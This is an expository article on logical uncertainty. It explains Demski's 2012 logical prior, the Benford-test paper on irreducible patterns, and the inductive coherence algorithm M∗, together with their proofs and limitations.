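# The Benford test and inductive coherence: two papers on logical uncertainty co-authored by Abram Demski

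## Giving probabilities to mathematical claims that are not yet settled

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, the definition of π determines whether its 10^100th decimal digit is a 7. A short program could compute the digit given enough time, but no computer can run it for that long. Most people asked for the probability that the digit is a 7 would answer 1/10. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that they give this answer even though nothing about the digit is random.

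The same kind of uncertainty arises whenever computing an answer takes more effort than the answer is worth. In *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein describe a logically uncertain reasoner as one that knows a program but not its output. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) gives the everyday example of choosing between quicksort and mergesort, two methods of sorting a list. Running both would show which is faster on the list at hand, but the list would then already be sorted, so the choice would no longer matter.

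Ordinary probability theory does not cover uncertainty about mathematical claims that are not yet settled. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) imagine an observer who knows what program a computer is running but is unsure what it will print. The observer may be unsure because the input was fixed by a coin toss they did not see. Thinking cannot reveal how the coin fell, but Bayes' theorem tells the observer how to learn from looking. The observer may also be unsure because the program computes something about the 87,653rd digit of π that nobody has worked out, and in that case they could find the answer by thought alone.

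The usual laws of probability rule out the answer 1/10 for the digit and allow only 0 or 1. Under one of these laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. If B is true, a calculation proves it, and a provable claim follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. So B must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. If B is false, the same argument gives its negation probability 1, so B has probability 0.

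This assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs. The statistician I. J. Good recognized the difficulty with this assumption in 1950. Real people fall far short of it. The logician Haim Gaifman gives the example of Marin Mersenne, who believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. The number is not prime, as a 1903 proof showed, so Mersenne's belief, combined with his other beliefs about multiplication, implied that 0 = 1.

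### Coherence

The technical name for a probability assignment that obeys these laws is a coherent distribution. Fix a theory T that is strong enough to describe computations, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A distribution P gives every sentence in the language of T a number from 0 to 1. In the definition of Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, P is coherent with respect to T if

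1. P(φ) = 1 whenever φ is a theorem of T, and
2. P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever T proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

The sign ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". The other familiar rules follow. Since φ and ¬φ exclude each other and "φ or ¬φ" is a theorem, P(φ) + P(¬φ) = 1, so any sentence that T refutes has probability 0. If T proves that φ implies ψ, then φ and ¬ψ exclude each other. Their probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, so P(φ) ≤ P(ψ).

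This leaves a choice of probabilities only for sentences that T can neither prove nor refute. A theory is complete if, for every sentence, it contains either the sentence or its negation. T has many complete, consistent extensions, and Gaifman showed in 1964 that every coherent distribution is a weighted mixture of them, in which P(φ) is the total weight of the extensions that contain φ. For example, if T is Peano arithmetic, it does not settle its own consistency. Some extensions therefore contain the statement that it is consistent and others contain the negation, and a coherent P may split its weight between the two groups in any proportion.

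By contrast, computation can settle a claim about a digit of π. The record of a finished computation amounts to a proof of its result, so a true claim about the output is a theorem. Theorems belong to every extension and so get probability 1. In Yuan's interpretation, a coherent distribution over Peano arithmetic expresses uncertainty about which of several structures is the true system of natural numbers, but not about the digits of π.

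A short diagonal argument shows that no program can compute a coherent distribution. Suppose a program computes such a distribution, P. We can then write a second program, D, which has access to its own code. D forms the sentence "D outputs 0", estimates the probability P gives that sentence to within 1/4, and outputs 1 if the estimate is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. D always finishes, so T proves what D outputs. If D outputs 1, then T refutes the sentence, P gives it 0, and the estimate was below 1/4, so D should have output 0. If D outputs 0, then T proves the sentence, P gives it 1, and the estimate was above 3/4, so D should have output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the program for P cannot exist.

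In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues treat a coherent distribution as the state of knowledge a reasoner might reach after thinking forever, a state that a program can at best approach.

### Demski's prior

In 2012 Abram Demski, then at the Institute for Creative Technologies in Los Angeles, published a coherent distribution that a program can approach. *Logical Prior Probability* starts with the universal distribution from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. This distribution comes from feeding random bits to a universal computer, and it predicts sequences of bits about as well as any computable method. It could be applied to logic by numbering all sentences and letting the nth bit represent whether the nth sentence is true. But nothing in the distribution marks the bits as sentences, so after a reasoner accepts some sentences as true, their logical consequences do not get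 probability 1.

Demski's alternative is to build a random theory one sentence at a time. A simple random grammar generates the sentences, choosing each piece of syntax with a fixed probability. (The numbering of symbols is also random. Each of the ten digits has a 1/11 chance of coming next, and so does the end of the number.) The process draws sentences forever, keeping each one unless it contradicts the sentences kept so far. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it is kept.

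The resulting prior is coherent. With probability 1, the grammar eventually generates every theorem, and the process keeps it because a theorem never contradicts a consistent set of sentences. The process never keeps a refutable sentence. Which other sentences it keeps depends on the early draws. Once the kept sentences rule out ¬A, no later draw can exclude A, so the process eventually draws A and keeps it. Each infinite run therefore yields a complete consistent theory, and the prior is a mixture of such theories, as Gaifman's result requires. Short sentences tend to come up early, which gives simple theories more weight.

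No program can carry out the step "discard it if it contradicts the others" in general, so Demski's approximation limits the search for a contradiction to time t. To estimate the probability of A, a program builds a theory by drawing random sentences one at a time. After each draw, it searches for a contradiction for time t and removes the newest sentence if it finds one. The run stops when the theory includes A or ¬A. The program records which it was, raises t and starts again with a new theory. The share of runs that end in A converges to the prior probability of A, because any given contradiction takes only finite time to find. As t grows, runs with an undetected contradiction become rare, while the chance of a consistent run does not shrink.

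Demski did not present this as a full solution to logical omniscience. He said that when the proof of a theorem is too long to find in the time available, the approximation treats the theorem like any undecided sentence, and its probability depends on how well it fits the evidence. The probability of "every x has property S" would then tend to rise as more instances proved true, though he could not make this precise. He also conceded that even with unlimited instances, the probability of the general claim need not approach 1. Hahn, writing up a workshop on the subject, lists another shortcoming of priors of this kind. A reasoner who learns that 90% of a list of statements are true should give each a probability of about 0.9, unless logical constraints require otherwise, but these priors do not produce that result.

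Two later accounts conflict over whether the prior gives positive probability to an axiom system with infinitely many axioms. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues call the requirement that it do so "uniform non-dogmatism" and credit Demski's 2012 paper with the first formal statement of it that they know of. In the same month, Soares (2016), also a co-author of *Logical Induction*, wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that Demski's prior gives the axioms of Peano arithmetic probability zero. He argues that the prior treats the infinitely many induction axioms independently, so the probability of getting all of them is zero. There is one induction axiom for each property that the language can express, and it states that if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

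The 2012 paper supports neither account as it stands. Demski states four requirements, all rules of coherence, and none of them mentions whole axiom systems, so the paper does not state the demand it is credited with. But the construction does give Peano arithmetic a positive probability, because its language has infinitely many predicate symbols beyond those that arithmetic needs. A single long sentence can use a spare symbol to mean "formula number f is true of the number x". The sentence states some basic facts of arithmetic, the finitely many rules by which the truth of a formula depends on the truth of its parts, and that induction holds for every formula number f. Every induction axiom follows from this sentence. Stephen Kleene proved in 1952 that spare predicates can compress infinite axiom systems in this way quite generally. The grammar has a small chance of generating that sentence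 first, and whenever it does, the theory includes all the Peano axioms. Soares's account fits a version of the prior restricted to the vocabulary of arithmetic, where no single consistent sentence implies all the induction axioms.

The point no longer matters in a later variant that Garrabrant developed with Fallenstein and Demski and describes in his series of forum posts, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. This variant draws random programs instead of random sentences. A program can print infinitely many sentences, and the process accepts all of its output or none. Any consistent axiom system that a program can list therefore has a probability at least as high as the chance of drawing such a program first.

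### Fixed sentences and sequences of sentences

An approximation scheme is a program M that takes a stage number n and a sentence φ and outputs a probability M_n(φ), using more computation at later stages. Demski's method is such a scheme, and for each fixed φ its outputs are guaranteed to converge to a coherent P(φ).

That guarantee puts very little constraint on the probabilities at any particular stage. A program could give probability 1 to every sentence until it finds a proof or a refutation, and the correct 1 or 0 from then on. It would converge to the right answer on every claim about a finished computation, yet it would give probability 1 to each of the ten possible values of a far digit of π until it had computed the digit. One could also require M_n to give probability 1 to every theorem with a proof of length n or less, a condition that Garrabrant and colleagues find in Demski's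 2012 paper. But as they point out in *Inductive Coherence*, M could still output anything for a sentence it has not yet proved or refuted.

In a passage reproduced in MIRI's *New paper*, Garrabrant notes that any machine that searches through all proofs will eventually get each provable or refutable sentence right, so success on a single sentence doesn't distinguish a good method from a bad one. He therefore considers an infinite sequence of claims that get harder as the machine's computing time grows. The nth claim is that digit number n↑↑↑↑n of π is a 5. One arrow means exponentiation, two mean repeated exponentiation, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it. The machine gets more time for later claims, but the digit's position grows much faster than the time does. Garrabrant judges the machine by whether its probabilities converge to 1/10 along the sequence.

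The probabilities can be arranged in a grid with one row for each sentence and one column for each stage. Convergence on a fixed sentence concerns a single row, and every row for a finished computation ends in 0 or 1. Garrabrant's criterion concerns the diagonal, M_1(φ_1), M_2(φ_2), M_3(φ_3), ..., where φ_n is still out of reach at stage n. If a program answers 1 until it finds a proof, its rows converge to the correct values, but its diagonal for the digits of π is all ones.

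Both papers Demski later co-authored judge a program along such sequences, but they set up the problem differently. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) drops the stages. Its program receives the number N of a sentence and gives one final probability within a time limit that depends on N, so there is only a diagonal. *Inductive Coherence* keeps the stages, so it has both rows and diagonals.

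### The two papers

The first paper, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, appeared as a MIRI technical report in October 2015 (Garrabrant et al., 2015). It gives an algorithm that learns how often claims of a certain kind are true and uses that frequency as its probability for such claims. Scott Garrabrant, Siddharth Bhaskar, Abram Demski, Joanna Garrabrant, George Koleszarik and Evan Lloyd wrote the report. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen joined them for the version they presented at AGI-16, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in New York in July 2016. Springer, which published the proceedings, lists Demski as corresponding author of that version (Garrabrant et al., 2016), which means he is the contact for readers, not necessarily that he did most of the work.

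*Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares, followed in April 2016. It was first titled "Uniform coherence", and some discussions of it still use that name. The paper is about logical relations between claims. If two claims exclude each other, a good program should give them probabilities that sum to at most 1, even before it can prove that they are exclusive. MIRI released the paper together with one on frequencies by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor. In the announcement, MIRI said both were based on work "spearheaded by Scott Garrabrant" and described the Benford report as a limited early version of the frequency work.

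Demski's contribution is easiest to identify in *Inductive Coherence*. Its algorithm modifies his 2012 prior, which draws random programs, and he was one of the three people who developed the modification.

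## The Benford test: learning how often similar claims are true

Benford's law describes how often each digit comes first in many collections of numbers. The digit d comes first with frequency log10(1 + 1/d), which is about 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and 4.6% for 9. *A local Benford Law for a class of arithmetic sequences* (Cai, Hildebrand and Li, 2018) traces the law to the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who noticed the pattern in tables of logarithms in 1881. The physicist Frank Benford later found it in data ranging from the areas of rivers to street addresses.

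The powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law. A number begins with 1 exactly when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is below log10(2), or about 0.301. Each multiplication by 3 adds log10(3), about 0.477, to the logarithm. Berger and Hill (2019) explain in *The Mathematics of Benford's Law* that log10(3) is irrational, and that the fractional parts of its multiples therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, by a theorem of Hermann Weyl. So about 30.1% of the powers of 3 begin with 1.

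The test of Garrabrant and colleagues uses the numbers 3↑ⁿ3, where n is the number of arrows between the two threes. These are powers of 3 that soon become too large to compute. With one arrow the number is 3³ = 27, and with two it is 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. With three it is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. This number is 3^m, where m is a tower one level shorter. The obvious way to find its first digit requires log10(3) to about as many decimal places as m has digits, which is more than any physical computer could store. But the number is a power of 3, so 0.301 is a reasonable probability for the claim that it begins with 1.

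The Benford test uses a numbered list φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... of all sentences in the language of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let s_n be the number of the sentence "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1". A program M that outputs a probability M(N) for each sentence φ_N passes the test if M(s_n) converges to log10(2) as n grows.

M must also respect a time limit, which depends on an increasing function T(N) that is at least N and at most 3↑^k N for some fixed number of arrows k. M may take on the order of T(N)·N⁴·log T(N) steps. This limit can be extremely high, since with k = 2, T(N) could be a tower of N threes. The numbers in the test sentences still outgrow it. Writing down n takes only about log n symbols, so if the list orders sentences by length, s_n grows no faster than some power of n. The time limit for s_n therefore involves a fixed number of arrows, while 3↑ⁿ3 gains an arrow each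 time n increases by one.

A number can be too large to compute and still have digits that are easy to find. For example, the last digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is always 7, because the last digits of powers of 3 repeat every four powers. Garrabrant's first version of the test, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, used the numbers n↑ⁿn. Whenever n is a power of 10, so is n↑ⁿn, and its first digit is 1. The right probability for a first digit of 1 was therefore 1 for those n and 0.301 for the rest. He switched to 3↑ⁿ3 to avoid these exceptions.

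### Irreducible patterns

A program that outputs 0.301 for every sentence passes the Benford test. To rule out trivial solutions, Garrabrant and colleagues require one program to find the right probability for every sequence of this kind, without knowing in advance which sequences will come up. They therefore had to define when a sequence of true and false sentences is as unpredictable as coin flips.

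A sequence can follow Benford's law overall and still have predictable first digits. The powers of 2 are an example. Cai and colleagues show that their first digits run 2, 4, 8, 1, 3, 6, 1, 2, 5, 1 and then repeat almost exactly. Doubling a number gives one that begins with 1 only when the original begins with 5 or more, and then it always does. Someone who knows the first digit of one power can therefore tell whether the next begins with 1, instead of giving that a probability of 0.301.

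The definition rules out exploitable regularities by testing subsets. An infinite set S of sentence numbers is an irreducible pattern with probability p if

1. ZFC proves or refutes every sentence in S,
2. some program recognizes whether N belongs to S within time T(N), and
3. there is a constant c such that, for every program W and every m ≥ 3, |r(m, W) − p| < c·K(W)·√(log log m)/√m.

In the third condition, W selects the members of S that it accepts within time T(N). K(W) is the length of W in bits, and r(m, W) is the fraction of the first m sentences W selects that are true (provable in ZFC), provided W selects that many. Suppose that sentences in S were true 40% of the time for even n and 20% of the time for odd n. The overall frequency would be 30%, but a short program could select only the even cases, where the frequency is 40%, so S would not be irreducible.

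The bound has to shrink as m grows, but slowly enough that a real coin would stay within it. After m flips, the observed frequency typically differs from p by an amount proportional to 1/√m. A bound proportional to 1/√m would fail, because over an infinite series of flips the difference exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√m infinitely often. By the law of the iterated logarithm, with probability 1 the difference keeps reaching a size proportional to √(log log m)/√m and, from some point on, stays within a fixed multiple of it. A bound that shrinks faster would therefore fail for a coin. With natural logarithms, √(log log m)/√m is about 0.015 at m = 10⁴ and 0.00017 at m = 10⁸.

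The bound includes the factor K(W) because it must hold for all programs at once. There can be as many as 2^k programs of k bits, and some of them will select an unusual subset of coin flips by luck, so longer programs get a wider margin. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the chance of a given program violating the bound falls so quickly as its margin widens that increasing c can make the sum of these chances over all programs arbitrarily small. So if independent coin flips decided which sentences in S were provable, S would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1.

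A program passes the generalized Benford test if the probabilities it assigns to the sentences in every irreducible pattern with probability p converge to p. These requirements cannot conflict, even though a sentence may belong to several patterns. If two irreducible patterns share infinitely many sentences, those sentences form a quickly recognizable subset of both. The fraction of them that are true must then converge to each pattern's probability, so the two probabilities are equal.

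The theory of algorithmic randomness has stricter definitions, which generally consider all computable tests and focus on fair coins. Garrabrant says in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* that he needs only a necessary condition, one that any good definition of "indistinguishable from a coin" should imply. A weaker condition also makes the theorem stronger, because more sequences satisfy it.

### The Solomonoff-style attempt

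Garrabrant first tried to adapt Solomonoff's theory of induction, which was also the starting point for Demski's prior. Garrabrant's version, described in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, computes as many early answers as time allows. It then draws random programs, favoring short ones, until one reproduces all of these answers within a time limit, and uses that program to guess the next answer. The programs may themselves use random bits.

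He had a reason to expect success. If a program does well on other sentences but uses the wrong frequency for the Benford sentences, adding an instruction to answer "true" 30.1% of the time on them lengthens the program by a fixed amount. The instruction multiplies its chance of getting all those answers right by a factor that grows without limit, so the corrected version should eventually outperform the original.

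The trouble is that the method judges a program on all its answers jointly. Garrabrant gave a concrete example a month later in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. Let f(n) be a sequence of 0s and 1s that takes 2^n steps to compute, and suppose no faster program can predict it better than a coin that gives 1 a third of the time. Build a new sequence E from f:

- at even positions, E(2k) = f(2k);
- at odd positions, E(2k+1) is 1 if f(2k+1) and f(10^k) differ, and 0 if they are equal.

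A program that has only about n² steps at position n should assign probability 1/3 to a 1 at even positions. At odd positions it should assign probability 4/9, which is the chance that two independent coin flips differ when each has a 1/3 chance of heads (2 × 1/3 × 2/3).

At position 10^k, however, a program has enough time to compute f(2k+1), which it could not do at the much earlier position 2k+1. If f(2k+1) is 0, then E(10^k) equals E(2k+1), so a program that repeats its earlier guess will be right at 10^k whenever it was right at 2k+1. If f(2k+1) is 1, reversing the guess has the same effect. A program that instead guesses again, answering 1 with probability 1/3, has a second chance to be wrong, and one mistake eliminates it. The selection therefore favors programs that copy or reverse their old guesses. At the positions 10^k, these programs answer 1 with probability 4/9 or 5/9 instead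 of the correct 1/3. The earlier guess was made without computing f(2k+1), so it is no evidence about E(10^k).

This shows that the method fails on a sequence built for the purpose. In reply to a comment on his original post, Garrabrant agreed that he had no proof that it fails on the full list of logical sentences. He believed, also without proof, that every method that samples programs by their complexity and number of correct answers fails in the same way. He later sketched a possible repair that combines only probabilities computed with equal resources, so that a program need not stay consistent with its "past dumber self". He did not know how well it would work.

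### The algorithm

The algorithm that passes the generalized test estimates frequencies directly, so it doesn't need a single program that got every past answer right. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a search for a reference class, a set of similar cases whose record can guide the estimate for a new one. For a sentence numbered N, the algorithm considers the candidate probabilities P = 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1. It also considers pairs of programs X and Y, each shorter than log N bits, that accept N within time T(N). X defines a reference class and Y picks out a subset of it in which the frequency of truth may differ. Both sets contain the sentence.

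For each pair, the algorithm goes through the numbers i = 1, 2, 3, ... up to N and selects those that both programs accept within time T(i). It spends up to T(N) steps on each selected sentence, searching for a proof or a refutation, and stops at the first sentence it cannot settle. If it skipped the hard sentences instead, it would get a biased sample whenever true sentences are quicker to settle than false ones. Let Q be the number of sentences it settles and F the fraction of these that are true. The score of the pair for the candidate P is

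max( K(X), |F − P|·√Q / (K(Y)·√(log log Q)) ).

For each P and each Y, the algorithm finds the lowest score over all X. For each P, it then takes the highest of these scores over all Y. It outputs the P for which this highest score is lowest.

The second term in the score, the misfit, is the distance between P and the observed frequency, divided by the margin in the definition of an irreducible pattern without the constant c. A long Y gets less weight because there are many long programs, and some will pick out an unusual subset by chance. The term K(X) penalizes complicated reference classes. Without it, the algorithm could keep the misfit low for any P by choosing an X that accepts only N, since that class has no earlier members to compare with P. Such an X would need about log N bits to specify N, so its penalty grows with N.

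Suppose X has 20 bits, Y has 5 bits, the observed frequency F is 0.301, and the candidate P is 0.5. (Real programs would be longer.) With Q = 10⁴ settled sentences and natural logarithms, the misfit is 0.199 × 100 / (5 × 1.49), or about 2.7. The score is the larger of 20 and 2.7, so P = 0.5 scores 20, the same as P = 0.301. The misfit is too small to count against P = 0.5. With Q = 10⁸, the misfit and the score are both about 233, while P = 0.301 still scores 20. This rules out P = 0.5 unless some other X gives it a low score against the same Y. When the sentence belongs to an irreducible pattern, the proof shows that no short X can keep that score low indefinitely.

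### Why the probabilities converge

Let S be an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be the program that recognizes S. The proof uses two lemmas about sentences in S.

**The right probability keeps a bounded score.** Take P to be p rounded down to a multiple of 1/N, and take X = Z. Whatever Y selects is then a subset of S, so the definition of an irreducible pattern keeps its frequency close to p. The misfit from this difference is below c, and rounding adds at most K(Z). The score is therefore below the constant C = K(Z) + c for every Y, however large N becomes. (In both versions of the paper, one line of this proof has ">" where "<" is meant.)

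**Every wrong probability eventually gets a score of at least C.** Suppose P differs from p by at least ε, and take Y = Z. Any X of C bits or more scores at least C because of its length, so only finitely many programs X remain to consider. If such an X shares only finitely many members with S, it eventually stops accepting new members of S and drops out of the search. Otherwise the shared members form an infinite subset of S, so F approaches p and stays away from P. Every sentence in S has a proof or a refutation, so as T(N) grows, the algorithm settles more of them and Q increases without limit. The misfit is at least ε·√Q/(K(Z)·√(log log Q)) − c, which eventually exceeds C.

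For N in S, the first lemma gives a candidate with a score below C, so the algorithm's output must also score below C. By the second lemma, once N is large enough, every candidate scoring below C is within ε of p. This holds for every ε, so the outputs converge to p, which proves the theorem.

### Limits of the result

The theorem about the generalized test needs no unproved assumption, but the claim that the algorithm passes the original Benford test depends on assuming that the sentences about 3↑ⁿ3 form an irreducible pattern with probability log10(2). Garrabrant and colleagues assume that these numbers follow Benford's law. They add that any other sequence that follows the law and grows fast enough could be used instead.

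Powers of 3 in general follow Benford's law, but this doesn't prove that the numbers 3↑ⁿ3 do, because they are an extremely sparse selection of those powers. One could select infinitely many powers of 3 that all begin with 7. Mathematicians cannot yet decide much simpler cases. Berger and Hill report that no theory can determine whether the sequence 1, 2, 5, 26, 677, ..., in which each number is 1 more than the square of the previous one, follows the law. Cai and colleagues list 2^(2^n) as open too. That sequence follows the law exactly when log10(2) is normal in base 2, meaning that all blocks of digits of the same length occur equally often in its binary expansion. In September 2026, *On Normality Preserving Operations* still described proving normality for familiar constants such as √2, e or π as a formidable problem. There seems to have been no proof for 3↑ⁿ3 by then either.

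Irreducibility would be even harder to prove. It would require finding the overall frequency and also showing that no program within the time limit can select a subset with a different frequency.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It tries about N values of P, up to N programs Y, up to N programs X and up to N earlier sentences, which gives the factor N⁴ in its running time of order T(N)·N⁴·log T(N). N is the sentence's position in a list of all sentences, so it is enormous even for short sentences. With an alphabet of ten symbols, a sentence of 20 symbols has a number around 10^20. Even with T(N) = N, the algorithm would need more than 10^100 steps for that sentence.

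The theorem also doesn't give a useful rate of convergence. The proof applies only after the algorithm has settled enough members of the pattern, which takes very long for the Benford sentences. With T(N) = 3^N and no shortcut for finding first digits, the algorithm could not settle the third sentence until N was a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes. A wider class, such as claims about powers of 3 in general, might provide evidence sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Garrabrant and colleagues say they aimed to show that the property is achievable. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor returned to the problem in their April 2016 paper, which treats it as one of online learning.

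The theorem guarantees nothing about the algorithm's probabilities outside irreducible patterns. It does not even guarantee that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues say the main drawback of their approach is that it isn't designed to satisfy the probability axioms in the limit.

They do obtain one result about individual sentences. The algorithm cannot revise its one answer for ψ, but ψ has longer equivalents, such as ¬¬ψ and ¬¬¬¬ψ, which come later in the list and so get more time. If ψ is provable, so are these equivalents, and they form an irreducible pattern with probability 1. The algorithm's probabilities for them therefore converge to 1. If ψ is refutable, they converge to 0.

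The argument fails if ZFC can neither prove nor refute ψ, because an irreducible pattern contains only sentences that ZFC settles. The probabilities along the double negations might then never converge. The 2015 preprint ends with two questions about this. Question 6.3 is whether some program passes the generalized Benford test and also converges, for every sentence ψ, to some value P(ψ) along its double negations. Question 6.5 is whether a program can do this with values P(ψ) that form a coherent distribution. In September 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues published the logical induction algorithm, which learns frequencies and has a coherent limit. However, it revises its probabilities in stages instead of giving one final answer.

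## Inductive coherence: respecting logical relations before they are proved

*Inductive Coherence* is about logical relations between sentences, which the algorithm for the Benford test ignores. Suppose that, for each input n, a program f outputs 0, outputs 1 or never halts. The claims "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" cannot both be true, so their probabilities should sum to at most 1, even if f(n) would take far too long to compute.

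### The three conditions

A sequence of sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... is quickly computable if some program writes out the sentences in order and reaches the nth in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Uniform Coherence*, the first version of the paper, define the property as follows. An approximation scheme M is inductively coherent with respect to a theory T if

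1. M_n(⊥) converges to 0, where ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1,
2. M_n(φ_n) converges whenever the sequence φ_n is quickly computable and T proves that each sentence in it implies the next, and
3. M_n(φ_n) + M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(χ_n) converges to 1 whenever the three sequences are quickly computable and T proves, for every n, that exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true.

For the program f, let φ_n be "f(n) = 0", ψ_n be "f(n) = 1" and χ_n be "f(n) outputs neither". These sentences are easy to write down, however long f(n) takes to run, and T proves that exactly one is true. By the third condition, their probabilities sum to 1 in the limit, so the sum of the probabilities of φ_n and ψ_n cannot keep exceeding 1 by any fixed amount.

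The second condition applies to sequences such as "program g halts within 2ⁿ steps", in which each claim implies the next. M's probabilities along such a sequence must converge, so they cannot, for example, keep swinging between 0.2 and 0.8.

### What follows from the conditions

Most of the consequences come from applying the third condition to well-chosen triples. If every φ_n is a theorem, then exactly one sentence in the triple (φ_n, ⊥, ⊥) is true. The probability of ⊥ goes to 0, so M_n(φ_n) goes to 1. For example, the last digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is always 7, so the probability M assigns to the nth such claim must converge to 1.

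The triple φ_n, ¬φ_n, ⊥ shows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1 in the limit. If T proves that φ_n and ψ_n are equivalent, then exactly one of ψ_n and ¬φ_n is true. M_n(φ_n) and M_n(ψ_n) therefore both get arbitrarily close to 1 − M_n(¬φ_n), so the difference between them goes to 0.

The same method extends to larger sets of alternatives. If exactly one of A, B, C and D is true, then in the limit the probabilities of A, B and "C or D" sum to 1, and so do those of C, D and "neither C nor D". Adding these two sums and subtracting the probabilities of "C or D" and "neither C nor D", which also sum to 1, leaves a total of 1 for A, B, C and D. Repeating this step covers any fixed number of alternatives. Garrabrant and colleagues later obtained a much broader result in *Logical Induction*, which covers all linear inequalities between probabilities that a program can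 list in polynomial time.

The second condition is needed for infinite lists of mutually exclusive claims. Let φ_n be the claim that the first run of 100 sevens in π begins at digit number 10ⁿ. At most one of these claims is true, and M_n(φ_n) must converge to 0. To prove this, let ψ_n be the claim that at least one of φ_1 to φ_n is true. Each ψ_n implies the next, so M_n(ψ_n) converges to some value p, and M_n(¬ψ_n) converges to 1 − p. M_n(ψ_{n−1}) also converges to p, because otherwise the probabilities of a sequence that alternates between ψ_{n−1} and ψ_n would not converge, although each sentence in it implies the next. Exactly one of ψ_{n−1}, φ_n and ¬ψ_n is true, so M_n(φ_n) converges to 1 − p − (1 − p) = 0.

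Finally, inductive coherence implies ordinary coherence in the limit. The constant sequence φ, φ, φ, … is quickly computable and each term implies the next, so the second condition makes M_n(φ) converge to some P(φ). P assigns probability 1 to every theorem. If φ and ψ are mutually exclusive, then the triple φ, ψ, ¬(φ ∨ ψ) gives P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

### Stages and running time

All these results concern the stage n from which M respects a pattern. They do not limit the running time of M_n, which Garrabrant and colleagues note may be exponential or worse.

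Even with a great deal of time at each stage, M cannot meet the definition by searching for proofs alone. Let g be any fast-growing computable function. Kurt Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence φ_n which states that T has no proof of φ_n with fewer than g(n) symbols. If T had such a proof, it could also refute φ_n by checking that proof, so a consistent T has none. T can then prove φ_n by checking every candidate proof with fewer than g(n) symbols. Each φ_n is therefore a theorem that is quick to write down but has no proof shorter than g(n) symbols. If g grows faster than the length of the longest proof M_n has time to examine, M must become confident in φ_n without finding a proof.

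Although the requirement covers only quickly computable sequences, M also respects slower patterns, at later stages. If a program needs 2^k steps to write its kth sentence, another program can repeat each sentence until the next is ready. The padded sequence is quickly computable, and the kth sentence first appears around position 2^k. Garrabrant built this into the definition he posted in August 2015, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, where patterns that take longer to express have more time to be recognized.

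### The algorithm M∗

The algorithm that satisfies the three conditions, M∗, approximates the variant of Demski's prior that draws random programs. At stage n, it does the following:

1. It starts a collection of sentences with the first n axioms of T.
2. It draws 2ⁿ random strings of 2ⁿ bits each.
3. It runs each string as a program for 2ⁿ steps and reads the output as a list of sentences.
4. It goes through the lists in order and adds each one to the collection if the enlarged collection passes a consistency check, Con_n. Otherwise it discards the whole list.

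M∗_n(φ) is the probability that the final collection contains φ. M∗ computes it exactly by going through every possible set of random strings.

Repeated draws are necessary because a single program may print neither a sentence X nor its negation. With only one draw, the probabilities of X and ¬X would sum to less than 1. Demski writes in *The Two Update Problem Part 3* that the modified prior came from the idea of drawing programs repeatedly, each consistent with the earlier ones.

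The consistency check, Con_n, rejects a collection if some proof of length 2ⁿ or less derives a contradiction from it. It also rejects a collection if, for some sentence φ of length 2ⁿ or less, it would reject some part of the collection both with φ added and with ¬φ added.

Without the second rule, a collection could pass even if adding either φ or ¬φ to it would lead to a short contradiction. The run would then discard both sentences, and their probabilities would again sum to less than 1. Such a collection is inconsistent, because one of φ and ¬φ must be true. But the proof of its inconsistency combines two shorter proofs and may be longer than 2ⁿ, so the first rule could fail to reject it. The second rule rejects it without excluding any consistent collection. Garrabrant's earlier description in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* assumed a checker with this property.

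Both φ_n and ¬φ_n must also be drawn. A program that prints only φ_n needs a fixed number of bits plus about 2 log2(n) bits to specify n, so the chance of drawing it is at least a constant divided by n². Since there are 2ⁿ draws, the chance of never drawing it goes to 0 as n grows.

### Programs instead of sentences

The 2012 prior could imitate a program E by drawing the sentence "every claim that E prints is true". *Why the Modified Demski Prior is Better than the Original* explains why this sentence is not equivalent to the program. Suppose E prints, for each n, the claim that no proof with n symbols derives a contradiction from T. T can prove each claim by checking a finite number of candidates. But T cannot prove that all of the claims are true, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

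The sentence "some claim that E prints is false" is therefore consistent with T. The 2012 process may draw and keep this sentence first, in which case it must later discard the sentence "every claim that E prints is true". The modified process draws E itself. Every claim E prints is a theorem, so no consistent set of earlier sentences can exclude E. The proof for M∗ relies on this difference. The same proof fails for the 2012 approximation, though the approximation may still have the property.

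### Why M∗ accepts theorems without their proofs

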